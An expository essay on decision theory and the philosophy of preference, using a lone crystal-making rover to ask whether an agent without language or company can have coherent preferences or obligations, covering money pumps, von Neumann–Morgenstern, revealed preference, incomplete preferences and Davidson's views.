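# Whether an agent without language or company can have a coherent utility function

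## The question, its terms and the example of a lone agent

A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Economists fit such functions to shoppers, firms and sometimes animals, and AI researchers write them for machines. The textbook agent, though, is usually a person who can say what she wants and has other people to trade with and let down. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how much of the theory applies to a lone agent, meaning one that has never had a language or dealt with other agents. They disagree about whether such an agent can have preferences, whether those preferences can be coherent, and whether it can have obligations.

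The example is a rover alone on a lifeless planet. Engineers built it to make crystals by scooping up dust, melting it with a mirror and letting it cool. It has wheels, a battery, a camera and a controller that sets where it drives next, but no radio and no language. The engineers died long ago, and nothing else on the planet moves. Does the rover prefer more crystals to fewer, and ought it to make them? It isn't obvious whether grinding its whole stock back into dust would be a wrong, a breakdown or a change of routine.

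An animal that cannot speak and has never met another animal could also serve as the example, but such animals are rare, and we can say exactly what is inside a rover.

### Preference, utility and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent compares items by value rather than making a claim of fact. Saying that a rover evaluates things already assumes a good deal about it, so it is safer to define a preference as a ranking of one outcome above another that shows in choice or guides it. This definition covers two different uses of the word. An economist can infer a ranking from an agent's choices without any view of what happens inside the agent, while a psychologist may mean something inside the agent that causes those choices.

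Suppose the rover can spend the day at one of three sites. The ridge yields ten crystals, the crater four and the dune none. When offered two sites, the rover chooses the ridge over either of the others, and the crater over the dune. Decision theorists write this ranking as ridge ≻ crater ≻ dune, where ≻ stands for strict preference. A utility function u fits the ranking if u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters, as Collins shows in *Utility* with a ranking of fruit, so 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 300, 2 and 1. The crystal counts 10, 4 and 0 also fit, but the ranking gives no more reason to treat them as the rover's real utilities than any other numbers in the same order. The sizes of the gaps start to matter only when the agent chooses among gambles.

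A fault could make the rover's preferences cyclic. When the controller compares only the ridge and the dune, glare from the ridge disrupts the camera and the rover heads for the dune. Its preferences are then ridge ≻ crater ≻ dune ≻ ridge. No utility function fits them, because u(ridge) > u(crater) > u(dune) > u(ridge) would make u(ridge) greater than itself. Coherence is the absence of conflict among preferences, especially cycles like this one, so that some utility function fits them.

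Preferences can form a cycle even when the agent's camera works and each judgement looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally good to her.

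The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that an agent who has them can be led to give up resources and gain nothing. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and she ends with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The rover has no dealer to trade with, but it can lose battery charge in a similar way. If its controller compares the present site with one other site at a time, in an order that follows the cycle, the rover drives from ridge to dune to crater and back to the ridge. If each leg uses one percent of its battery, it ends where it began with three percent less charge. The argument assumes that the agent will always give up a further amount for each change, however much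 it has already given up. A controller that also monitored the battery might stop after one lap, but the rover would still have a cycle in its preferences among the sites.

Coherence also doesn't require the agent to rank everything. Decision theorists often add completeness, the condition that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Preferences and Utility*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, defends this condition on the grounds that an agent must act, and that in acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to the other. But a rover that has never had to choose between ten cloudy crystals and four clear ones may have nothing in it that determines whether it prefers one set or is indifferent. This gap doesn't put its preferences in conflict. Numbers can still agree with every preference the rover does have, although they will also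 rank pairs that it leaves unranked.

Coherence also doesn't determine what is worth having. The same textbook section places no condition on the shape of a rational agent's utility function. A rover that always drove to the dune when it could, and to the crater only when it couldn't, would have coherent preferences even though it would collect no crystals.

### Stipulated, ascribed and held utility

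Whether one can specify preferences for the rover depends on who does the specifying. An engineer can stipulate a utility function by writing in her notebook, before launch, that utility equals the number of crystals. An observer with a telescope can ascribe one by following the wheel tracks and finding numbers that fit them. The rover itself can hold one if its controller contains a quantity for each plan that stands for the crystals the plan should yield, and the rover carries out the plan with the highest value because that value is the highest. *Utility Functions*, an appendix to an AI safety textbook, defines a utility function as "a mathematical representation of preferences", which leaves open whether the representation is in the notebook, in the observer's head or in the machine.

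The answers differ for some rovers that are easy to build. For one rover, the engineer uses her function only at her desk, to work out the best response to each sensor reading, and loads the rover with the resulting table. She has stipulated a utility function, and the observer may well ascribe the same one, but nothing on board scores anything. A second rover does score its plans, but its camera registers every glinting object as a crystal, so it piles up glassy pebbles. The engineer stipulated a preference for crystals, but the observer, who hasn't seen her notebook, ascribes a preference for pebbles. A third rover's wheels sink into sand on the first day. Its controller goes on scoring plans for years, but the observer has no choices from which to infer a utility function.

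In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) gave practical reasons for ascribing goals to a program even when its complete listing is available. The program's state may be hard to observe directly, and simulating it might run a billion times too slowly. He also remarked that the ascribed goals will probably be close to what the designer intended, which makes debugging easier. The two can still differ when the program has a bug.

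It is easy to ascribe beliefs and desires to an object. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how people do this. They treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett applied the method to a lectern, ascribing to it the belief that it was at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there. The resulting prediction, that the lectern would stay put, was correct, but he did not count the lectern as a believer because the method predicted only what was already known. Applied to people, animals and chess computers, the method gives many predictions that could not be made in practice without it.

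Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, and that there is no further fact for a sceptic to ask about. He added that any system complicated enough to pass this test in an interesting way must have a rather special internal structure. So on his view, successfully ascribing a utility function to an agent is nearly the same as the agent having one. He argued for this conclusion, but others reject it.

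Whether preferences are real states of the agent or merely redescriptions of behaviour is disputed even for human beings. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defended the first view, holding that preferences are as real as electrons. They treated choices as evidence for preferences, distinct from the preferences themselves, just as pots and pans are an archaeologist's evidence about the people who used them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sided with the economists who tie preference to choice, and argued that their view suits philosophers who want everyday psychological explanations. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argued that treating utilities as psychological states works better for describing agents, but that advice about how to choose requires the behavioural reading.

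One could inspect a rover's controller to find out whether it scores its plans. That would not settle whether scoring plans amounts to wanting something, and language is relevant to this second question.

### The theorist's language and the agent's

A theorist needs language to write "the rover prefers ten crystals to four", just as a geologist needs language to write that a volcano is about to erupt. Neither description implies that the thing described has language.

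McCarthy ascribed beliefs and a goal to a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The three possible beliefs were that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal was that the room should be OK. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, but he distinguished the beliefs from the language used to describe them. The thermostat need not understand the concept of "too cold", and the inner structure of the sentence "is a part of our language, not its".

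Dennett made the same point by starting with the thermostat and adding to it. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, we can credit it with registering that something is too much one way or the other, and responding. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if connected to a throttle. To tie its states to room temperature in particular, we have to give it an eye for shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another use for the device without changing how it works. Only one of these additions, the ear, involves language.

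The enriched thermostat has more internal representation, meaning states that stand for things and that the device uses to select its actions. A public language is a system of signs that speakers share and use to tell one another things. The rover has no language in this public sense, but it may have plenty of internal representation, such as a map of the three sites and a running count of crystals. It may even have sentences in memory, since McCarthy described programs that store what they know as sentences of formal logic and draw inferences from them. Such a program could run without ever communicating with anyone. Part of the philosophical dispute is over how far internal representation can substitute for a public language.

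An agent without language might also lack some preferences but still have others. Dennett asked how any creature could come to want a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without words. He also noted that language can force people to state a desire more precisely than they feel it, as when a customer who orders baked beans is asked how many he wants. Neither example rules out a simple desire for food, so it would take a stronger argument to show that agents without language have no preferences at all.

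### Obligation, and the lack of company

Preference differs from obligation even in people, who often want to do what they have no duty to do and often have duties they do not want to carry out. An obligation is a requirement that binds an agent whether or not it wants to comply, and that the agent often owes to someone. In the engineer's notebook, ten crystals rank above four. The notebook does not contain the word "must", and adding it would not obviously oblige the rover to do anything.

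The claim that the rover "ought" to drive to the ridge can be meant in three ways. It may mean that going there is the best means to what the rover prefers, which appeals to an instrumental requirement to take the means to one's ends or give up the ends. It may mean that a rover in working order would go there, which appeals to a standard of correctness that makes a performance right or mistaken and not just usual or unusual. Or it may mean that the rover has a duty to go. A rover with a cracked mirror fails to work as its makers intended, but few people would say that it has neglected its duty. McCarthy was happy to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but he thought that one might have to consider a machine as part of some kind of society before ascribing morality to what it does.

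His caution concerns company, which is distinct from language. Robinson Crusoe, philosophers' standard example of a person who goes on following rules alone, can talk to himself but has a language and nobody to use it with. A wolf in a pack has company but no language. The rover has neither, so an argument based on either lack could apply to it. If preference requires language, neither the wolf nor the rover has preferences, but Crusoe still does. If right and wrong performance requires a community, the wolf may be in a better position than the rover, and Crusoe, who is not a lone agent in the sense used here, becomes a hard case because he once had a community and learned his words there.

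The engineers shaped the rover, but they don't count as company because it never interacted with them, just as an animal never interacts with its remote ancestors. A maker's intentions might still set a standard for a thing long after the maker has gone, but that possibility bears more on correctness than on preference.

On one view, an agent has preferences if it chooses consistently, so the rover has a utility function by the theorems that derive utility from choice. Donald Davidson held that a creature without a language has no propositional attitudes (mental states directed at something that could be the case) and therefore no preferences. Others hold that a performance can be right or mistaken only by a standard that a community maintains, so the rover cannot even make a crystal badly. Some philosophers think an agent can have obligations only to somebody else, which would leave the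 rover with none, while others think an agent can have them entirely alone. Much depends on how consistently speechless creatures in fact choose, whether behaviour ever singles out one utility function from its rivals, and whether the rover's function would be about crystals, pebbles or a number in its own memory.

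## The view that consistent choices are enough

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. None of the conditions requires language or a second agent. If meeting them is enough to have a utility function, the rover can have one just as a person can.

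### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The four conditions, or axioms, are about lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of ten crystals and a 50% chance of none. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms for any lotteries X, Y and Z, in roughly these terms:

- Completeness: the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
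- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

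The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The proof in *Preferences and Utility* also gives a method for finding the utilities. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

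Suppose the rover's best day yields ten crystals and its worst yields none, so that u(10) = 1 and u(0) = 0. It is indifferent between four crystals for certain and a 50% chance of ten, so u(4) = 0.5, and between seven for certain and an 80% chance of ten, so u(7) = 0.8. We can now predict a choice that nobody has seen the rover make, between four crystals for certain and a 60% chance of seven. Since seven crystals are worth an 80% chance of ten to the rover, a 60% chance of seven is worth a 48% chance of ten. The gamble's expected utility is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is less than u(4), so the rover should take the four.

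A rover that maximised its average number of crystals would gamble, since a 60% chance of seven averages 4.2, which is more than a certain four. So the function that fits this rover differs from the one in the engineer's notebook, where utility was the number of crystals. Both functions rank ten crystals above seven and seven above four, so only the rover's choices involving gambles can show which function fits it.

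The numbers are unique except for their zero point and unit. We can multiply all of them by a positive number and add a constant, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and every prediction stays the same. The values 0, 50, 80 and 100 would work equally well. Squaring the original numbers would keep their order but change the predictions. Four crystals would then have a utility of 0.25, and the rover would no longer be indifferent between them and a 50% chance of ten. Ratios between gaps in utility also stay fixed, which a ranking of the rover's sites alone could not establish. The gap between none and four is always two and a half times the gap between seven and ten.

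### Gambles without words

The rover can't be told the odds of a gamble, as a person can, but it can learn them by experience. Suppose that haze covers a certain basin on half of all days, and that the rover can make ten crystals there on a clear day and none on a hazy one. After a few hundred visits, it will have recorded success on about half of them. When it chooses between the basin and a site that always yields four crystals, it is choosing between a lottery and a sure thing. An observer can find its point of indifference by watching it choose among basins with different amounts of haze and noting where its choices switch. Experimenters offer gambles to animals in much the same way.

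The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so the observer has to assume that the rover has learned them. With the numbers above, the rover should switch to gambling on seven crystals once the chance of success passes 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. It would need to tally about 1,500 visits before it could reliably distinguish 60% from 62.5%. Until then, a surprising choice may come from a poor estimate rather than an unexpected preference. The statistician Leonard Savage later showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices.

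Being able to talk about gambles doesn't make people follow the axioms, either. *Preferences and Utility* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The rover may have many other faults, but it can't make this mistake, because it never hears a description.

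### Revealed preference

Economists can also infer an agent's preferences without gambles, by observing what it buys, a method Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. If the agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the first. The method requires prices and a budget, and the rover has both if we count battery charge as money.

Suppose the rover makes clear crystals and cloudy ones, and spends eight units of charge a day. On the first day a clear crystal costs one unit and a cloudy one two, and the rover makes two clear and three cloudy. On the second day the costs are the other way round, and it makes three clear and two cloudy. Each bundle cost the full eight units on the day the rover made it:

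| | Cost of 2 clear, 3 cloudy | Cost of 3 clear, 2 cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| First day (clear 1, cloudy 2) | 8 (chosen) | 7 |
| Second day (clear 2, cloudy 1) | 7 | 8 (chosen) |

On the first day the rover could have made the second day's bundle and had a unit of charge left for something more. If more is always better, its choice that day reveals a strict preference for the first bundle, but its choice on the second day reveals the opposite.

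The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such conflicts. Under GARP, if a chain of choices reveals that bundle x is at least as good as bundle y, the agent must not choose y when x would have cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of choices from such budgets satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function on which more is always better fits every choice in the record. Without the condition that more is always better, the result would be trivial, because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any record.

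The rover's conflicting choices also waste charge, even with no dealer on the planet. It used 16 units to make five clear and five cloudy crystals, but would have used only 14 if it had made the same two bundles in the opposite order. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) similarly defines a money pump in a record of purchases as the total amount by which the chosen bundles cost more than they would have if bought in a different order. A record contains no money pump exactly when it fits an agent that maximises the utility of its goods minus what it pays for them, which is a stricter test than GARP.

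Few real agents pass even GARP. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people make 108 choices each in a brain scanner. For each choice, participants picked a point on a budget line, and each point represented a lottery with an even chance of two prizes. None of the 33 satisfied GARP, but their choices were far from random. The median participant had 59 violations, compared with a median of about 4,568 in 25,000 simulations of random choice. The Afriat index, which is roughly the fraction of each budget that must be ignored to remove the violations, had a median of under 4% for the participants and 52% for the simulations.

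If having a utility function required perfect consistency, none of these people would have one. Anyone who holds that consistent choice is enough for preference therefore has to accept that agents can be more or less consistent, and that a function can describe an agent approximately. The rover would not have to be perfectly consistent either.

### From a pattern to a preference

Even if a theorem shows that an agent chooses as if it were maximising utility, someone can still object that it isn't really doing so. Dennett's answer to this objection is the best-known philosophical defence of the view that consistent choices are enough. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what an agent will do from what it ought to believe and want. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the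 design stance, in which one predicts that it will work as its maker intended.

Dennett imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict human behaviour atom by atom, including every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders shares. If they had only the physical stance, though, they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He concluded that the pattern is real, and that anyone who doesn't see it has missed something about the world. Similarly, a physicist watching the rover could predict each turn of its wheels and still miss that it would have reached the ridge by another route if a boulder had blocked the first.

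Dennett's test also requires more than Afriat's theorem does, because, as the lectern example showed, fitting what is already known isn't enough. The rover's utilities went slightly further, since two points of indifference were enough to predict that it would prefer four crystals to a 60% chance of seven. If many such predictions came true, Dennett would accept that the rover really had that preference, even though it has no language.

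His argument is strongest against someone who thinks preferences are something beyond all the behaviour, and weaker against someone who thinks a speechless agent's behaviour can never be rich enough to justify ascribing a belief or desire with definite content. The forecast used four numbers and three sites, and a critic could accept all four numbers but still deny that the rover has any idea what a crystal is.

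### Writing an objective into a machine

An engineer doesn't have to wait for choices before she writes down a utility function. AI researchers usually stipulate one through a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The agent's task is to find a policy, a rule for acting in each state, that maximises the expected value of

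R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward on the first day, R₁ the reward on the second, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a rover in the crater earns four crystals a day. It could instead spend one day driving to the ridge, earning nothing, and then earn ten a day from then on. With a discount factor of γ, staying is worth 4/(1 − γ) and driving is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so the rover should drive whenever γ is above 0.4. If γ is 0.9, staying is worth 40 and driving 90. This calculation settles what the rover should do, and it doesn't require the rover to have language or company.

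In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. His examples of goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. He expected members of a social species to care about things like reputation and loyalty to their group, but thought an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

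Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out which plans produce the most paperclips. That is a factual question, and an agent could choose its actions by answering it even if nobody paid it. The aliens only give us a motive, and the question remains without them, so the argument doesn't depend on company. Arbital adds that the thesis doesn't cover every agent design. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of a general-purpose agent, can be given only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

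Bostrom wrote that for an agent to have a set of motivations, that set "may need to be functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". A rover would fail this condition if it computed its reward every evening and stored it in memory that no other component reads. Its engineer would have installed a utility function, but the rover would drive to the same places if she deleted it. In the terms used earlier, the function is stipulated, but the rover doesn't hold it.

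The thesis assumes that a machine can have final goals, so we can't use it to prove that the rover has any. But Bostrom didn't need goals to be much like human desires. He allowed for a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, provided its makers could get it to pursue any given goal. So a philosopher could refuse to call the rover's states desires and still accept everything Bostrom claims about what it would do.

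In Bostrom's account, an agent might change its goals to look trustworthy to possible partners, or because other agents have preferences about what it wants. A rover on an empty planet has neither reason, but it might still drop part of its utility function to save memory if that part would hardly ever affect a decision.

### Money pumps without a dealer

The first money pump in print appeared in a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. It works like the stamp dealer's trades, with a dean charging for swaps among three academic posts. Donald Davidson later denied that creatures without language have preferences.

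*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) finds this standard version unconvincing, because an agent that knows what is coming can avoid the loss. For example, the rover with the faulty camera prefers the ridge to the crater, the crater to the dune and the dune to the ridge. It starts at the ridge and can move to the dune, then to the crater, and then back to the ridge for one percent of its charge. If it looks ahead, it sees that once at the crater it would give up that charge to return to the ridge. It prefers the dune to being at the ridge with less charge, so it stops at the dune and loses nothing.

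Other versions exploit agents with foresight by putting the loss first. Suppose that in the morning the rover can spend one percent of its charge to lock its wheels, which keeps it at the ridge. If it doesn't, it can drive to the crater at noon or, if it is still at the ridge in the evening, roll down to the dune. It could stay at the ridge without using any charge by doing nothing all day. But it can foresee that in the evening it would choose the dune over the ridge. At noon, therefore, its real alternatives would be the crater and the dune, and it would choose the crater. So in the morning its real alternatives are the locked ridge and the crater, and since it prefers the ridge by more than one percent of charge, it locks its wheels. It has used charge to stay where it could have stayed without using any, and nobody else was involved.

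This is a good reason for an engineer to remove the cycle, if she expects the agent to face choices in that order on the planet. But it doesn't guarantee that a lone agent will be coherent, because a cycle among sites that never come up together does the agent no harm.

Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, presented the argument against cycles as one of a large family of "coherence theorems". Thornley replied that there are no such theorems, if a coherence theorem must prove that agents will play dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects its axioms to expected utility, but showing that agents who violate the axioms are open to losses takes a separate money-pump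 argument, with assumptions of its own. Gustafsson offers such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. But his arguments for the last three all assume completeness, so much of the case depends on whether an agent has to be able to rank all its options.

### Preferences with gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is appropriate or even convenient. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the axiom. In an example of his that Gustafsson cites, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. The preference needn't flip at an exact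 probability, because the person may have no preference either way across a range of probabilities.

The textbook defence of completeness is that an agent has to act, and so implicitly ranks its options. This overlooks the difference between indifference and a gap in the agent's preferences. Thornley tells them apart by slightly improving one option. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that one. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

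The test requires no words. Suppose the rover sometimes goes for ten cloudy crystals and sometimes for four clear ones. An observer waits for a day when eleven cloudy crystals are available instead of ten. If the rover now takes the cloudy ones every time, it was probably indifferent before, and if its choices stay mixed, it probably has a gap in its preferences.

Decision theorists often represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one thing to another only when every function ranks it higher. The rover might have two functions, one on which a clear crystal is worth two cloudy ones and another on which it is worth three. Four clear crystals are then worth eight cloudy ones on the first function and twelve on the second. Nine, ten or eleven cloudy crystals are better than four clear ones on the first function but worse on the second, while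 thirteen are better on both.

Such a rover seems open to a money pump. It has ten cloudy crystals and can keep them or trade them for a choice between nine cloudy crystals and four clear ones. Its preferences allow it to give up the ten and then take the nine, which would leave it with nine cloudy crystals when it could have had ten. Gustafsson calls this pump non-forcing, because the rover could just as well have taken the four clear ones. He argues that the mistake is giving up the ten. They are gone by the second choice, and he thinks an agent should ignore what it can no longer have.

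Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A rover with this policy would remember the ten cloudy crystals it turned down and refuse the nine. He shows that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what choices are coming, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without making it act against a preference. Gustafsson would object that the lost crystals give the rover no reason to refuse the nine, but his objection is about what is rational, while Thornley is asking how capable artificial agents will behave. An engineer can build in the memory that the policy requires, and the rover will then avoid losing a crystal.

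Even if gaps in an agent's preferences don't have to cause losses, the agent might do better by closing them. John Wentworth once argued that nothing is wrong with an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it already has, and that it can be modeled as a committee whose members each hold a veto. Four years later, he and David Lorell took this back in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. So they agree that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the chances set so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Both gain because some of the mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Once the vetoes are gone,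 the pair behaves like one agent that prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom.

A rover whose controller has two such modules could rewrite itself in the same way, which suggests that gaps might be only temporary. Wentworth and Lorell admitted, however, that their committee members behave inconsistently, ignoring the future whenever they consider a swap but thinking ahead when they sign the contract. They suggested that this could still make sense where a designer or evolution sets the preferences beforehand. Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, objected that they had considered only this short-sighted veto rule and that other rules avoid the loss without closing the gap.

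*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports his side with proofs. Under its rule, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. Agents that follow the rule never choose a dominated plan, even under uncertainty, and some of their gaps remain however many choices they face. The contract in the pizza example is therefore only one way for agents with gaps to avoid waste.

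Gaps in an agent's preferences still cause a problem once gambles are involved. Suppose the rover with two utility functions is offered a coin toss. On heads it swaps ten cloudy crystals for four clear ones, and on tails it swaps four clear ones for eleven cloudy. It doesn't prefer either swap to keeping what it has. Yet on both of its functions the toss is worth half a cloudy crystal on average, so it should prefer the toss. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that an agent with gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both the independence axiom and the principle that one should prefer a gamble only if one prefers some possible result of it to some possible result of the alternative. That makes it harder to say what an agent with gaps should do, but the difficulty is the same for an agent that can talk.

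## The view that having preferences requires language

Donald Davidson ran experiments on choice in the 1950s, and by 1975 he was arguing that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes, including preferences. He didn't dispute the theorems that derive utilities from choices. If he was right, the rover has no preferences for its utilities to describe, though the utilities may still predict where it will drive.

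Donald Davidson argued for this view mainly in two short papers, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) shows how his views on language fit with decision theory.

### From gambles to sentences

Davidson recalled in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection of his essays, that he learned decision theory from two Stanford colleagues, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey. He then rediscovered a result of the philosopher Frank Ramsey's and spent a couple of years on the subject, partly running experiments with Suppes.

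Ramsey had worked out how to infer both what an agent wants and what it believes from its choices, even though every choice among gambles depends on both. A rover that drives to the hazy basin may value ten crystals very highly, or it may just expect a clear day. His solution was to find an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose the rover prefers ten crystals to four, but doesn't care whether it gets ten on a hazy day and four on a clear one, or the other way round. If haze doesn't matter to it for its own sake, it must consider haze and clear weather equally likely. An observer can then use gambles on the weather to compare the differences between the rover's utilities, and use those utilities to work out its other probabilities.

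Experimenters usually describe such gambles in words. Davidson pointed out that the subjects are in effect choosing between sentences, and that the experimenter assumes he knows what those sentences mean to them. He added that experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment may be an example, if its two descriptions meant different things to the people who read them.

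Finding out what someone's words mean also involves two unknowns, belief and meaning. If a child sees a bull and says "That's a cow", the remark alone doesn't show whether she has a false belief about the animal or uses "cow" for bulls as well. Davidson's unified theory therefore has three unknowns, belief, desire and meaning. He tried to infer all three just from which of two sentences the agent would rather have true. An observer can use this evidence without knowing what either sentence means, but he can't use Ramsey's method, which relies on gambles. A gamble ties a prize to an event, and someone who doesn't yet understand a language can't tell which of its sentences do that.

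### The Bolker–Jeffrey framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already developed a decision theory that makes no direct use of gambles, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that derives its numbers from preferences. In the Bolker–Jeffrey framework, actions, events and prizes are all propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. The agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is how good it would be, by the agent's own lights, for the proposition to be true. If s and t can't both be true, then

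des(s or t) = w × des(s) + (1 − w) × des(t)

Here w is the probability of s divided by the combined probability of the two propositions, so the result is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability.

Suppose the rover's days can be rich, fair or poor in crystals. It gives a rich day a probability of 25% and a desirability of 2, a fair day 50% and 0, and a poor day 25% and −2. For the proposition that the day will be rich or fair, w is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, so the desirability is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0, or about 0.67. The proposition works like a gamble because it leaves open whether the day will be rich or fair.

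Jeffrey gave a desirability of 0 to any logical truth, such as "the day will be rich or it won't", since an agent has nothing to gain or lose from its being true. Given this convention, the desirabilities determine the probabilities:

prob(s) = 1 / [1 − des(s) / des(not s)]

A day that isn't rich has a desirability of about −0.67. Dividing 2 by −0.67 gives about −3, so the formula gives a rich day the correct probability of 1/4.

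An observer has only the rover's ranking of propositions to go on, however, and more than one set of numbers fits that ranking:

| Kind of day | First set: probability | First set: desirability | Second set: probability | Second set: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25% | 2 | 37.5% | 1.33 |
| Fair | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Poor | 25% | −2 | 12.5% | −4 |

Both sets of numbers rank a rich day first, then rich or fair, fair, fair or poor, and poor, with "rich or poor" tied with fair. A rover with the second set gives a rich day a higher probability and a poor day a lower desirability, but these differences cancel out and leave every preference the same. To get the second set from the first, we multiply each probability by 1 + des/4 and divide each desirability by the same amount.

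The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows less freedom than this, because it fixes the ratios between differences in utility. Here the difference between rich and fair equals the difference between fair and poor on the first set, but is only a third of it on the second. The extra freedom would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad a proposition could be, but there is a limit for the rover, which can make only so many crystals in a day. An observer can also remove the freedom by assuming that the rover's probabilities match the frequencies it has recorded. Davidson thought the freedom was appropriate, because interpreting speech leaves similar freedom. We can change what we take a person's words to mean, within limits, if we compensate by changing the beliefs we ascribe to her.

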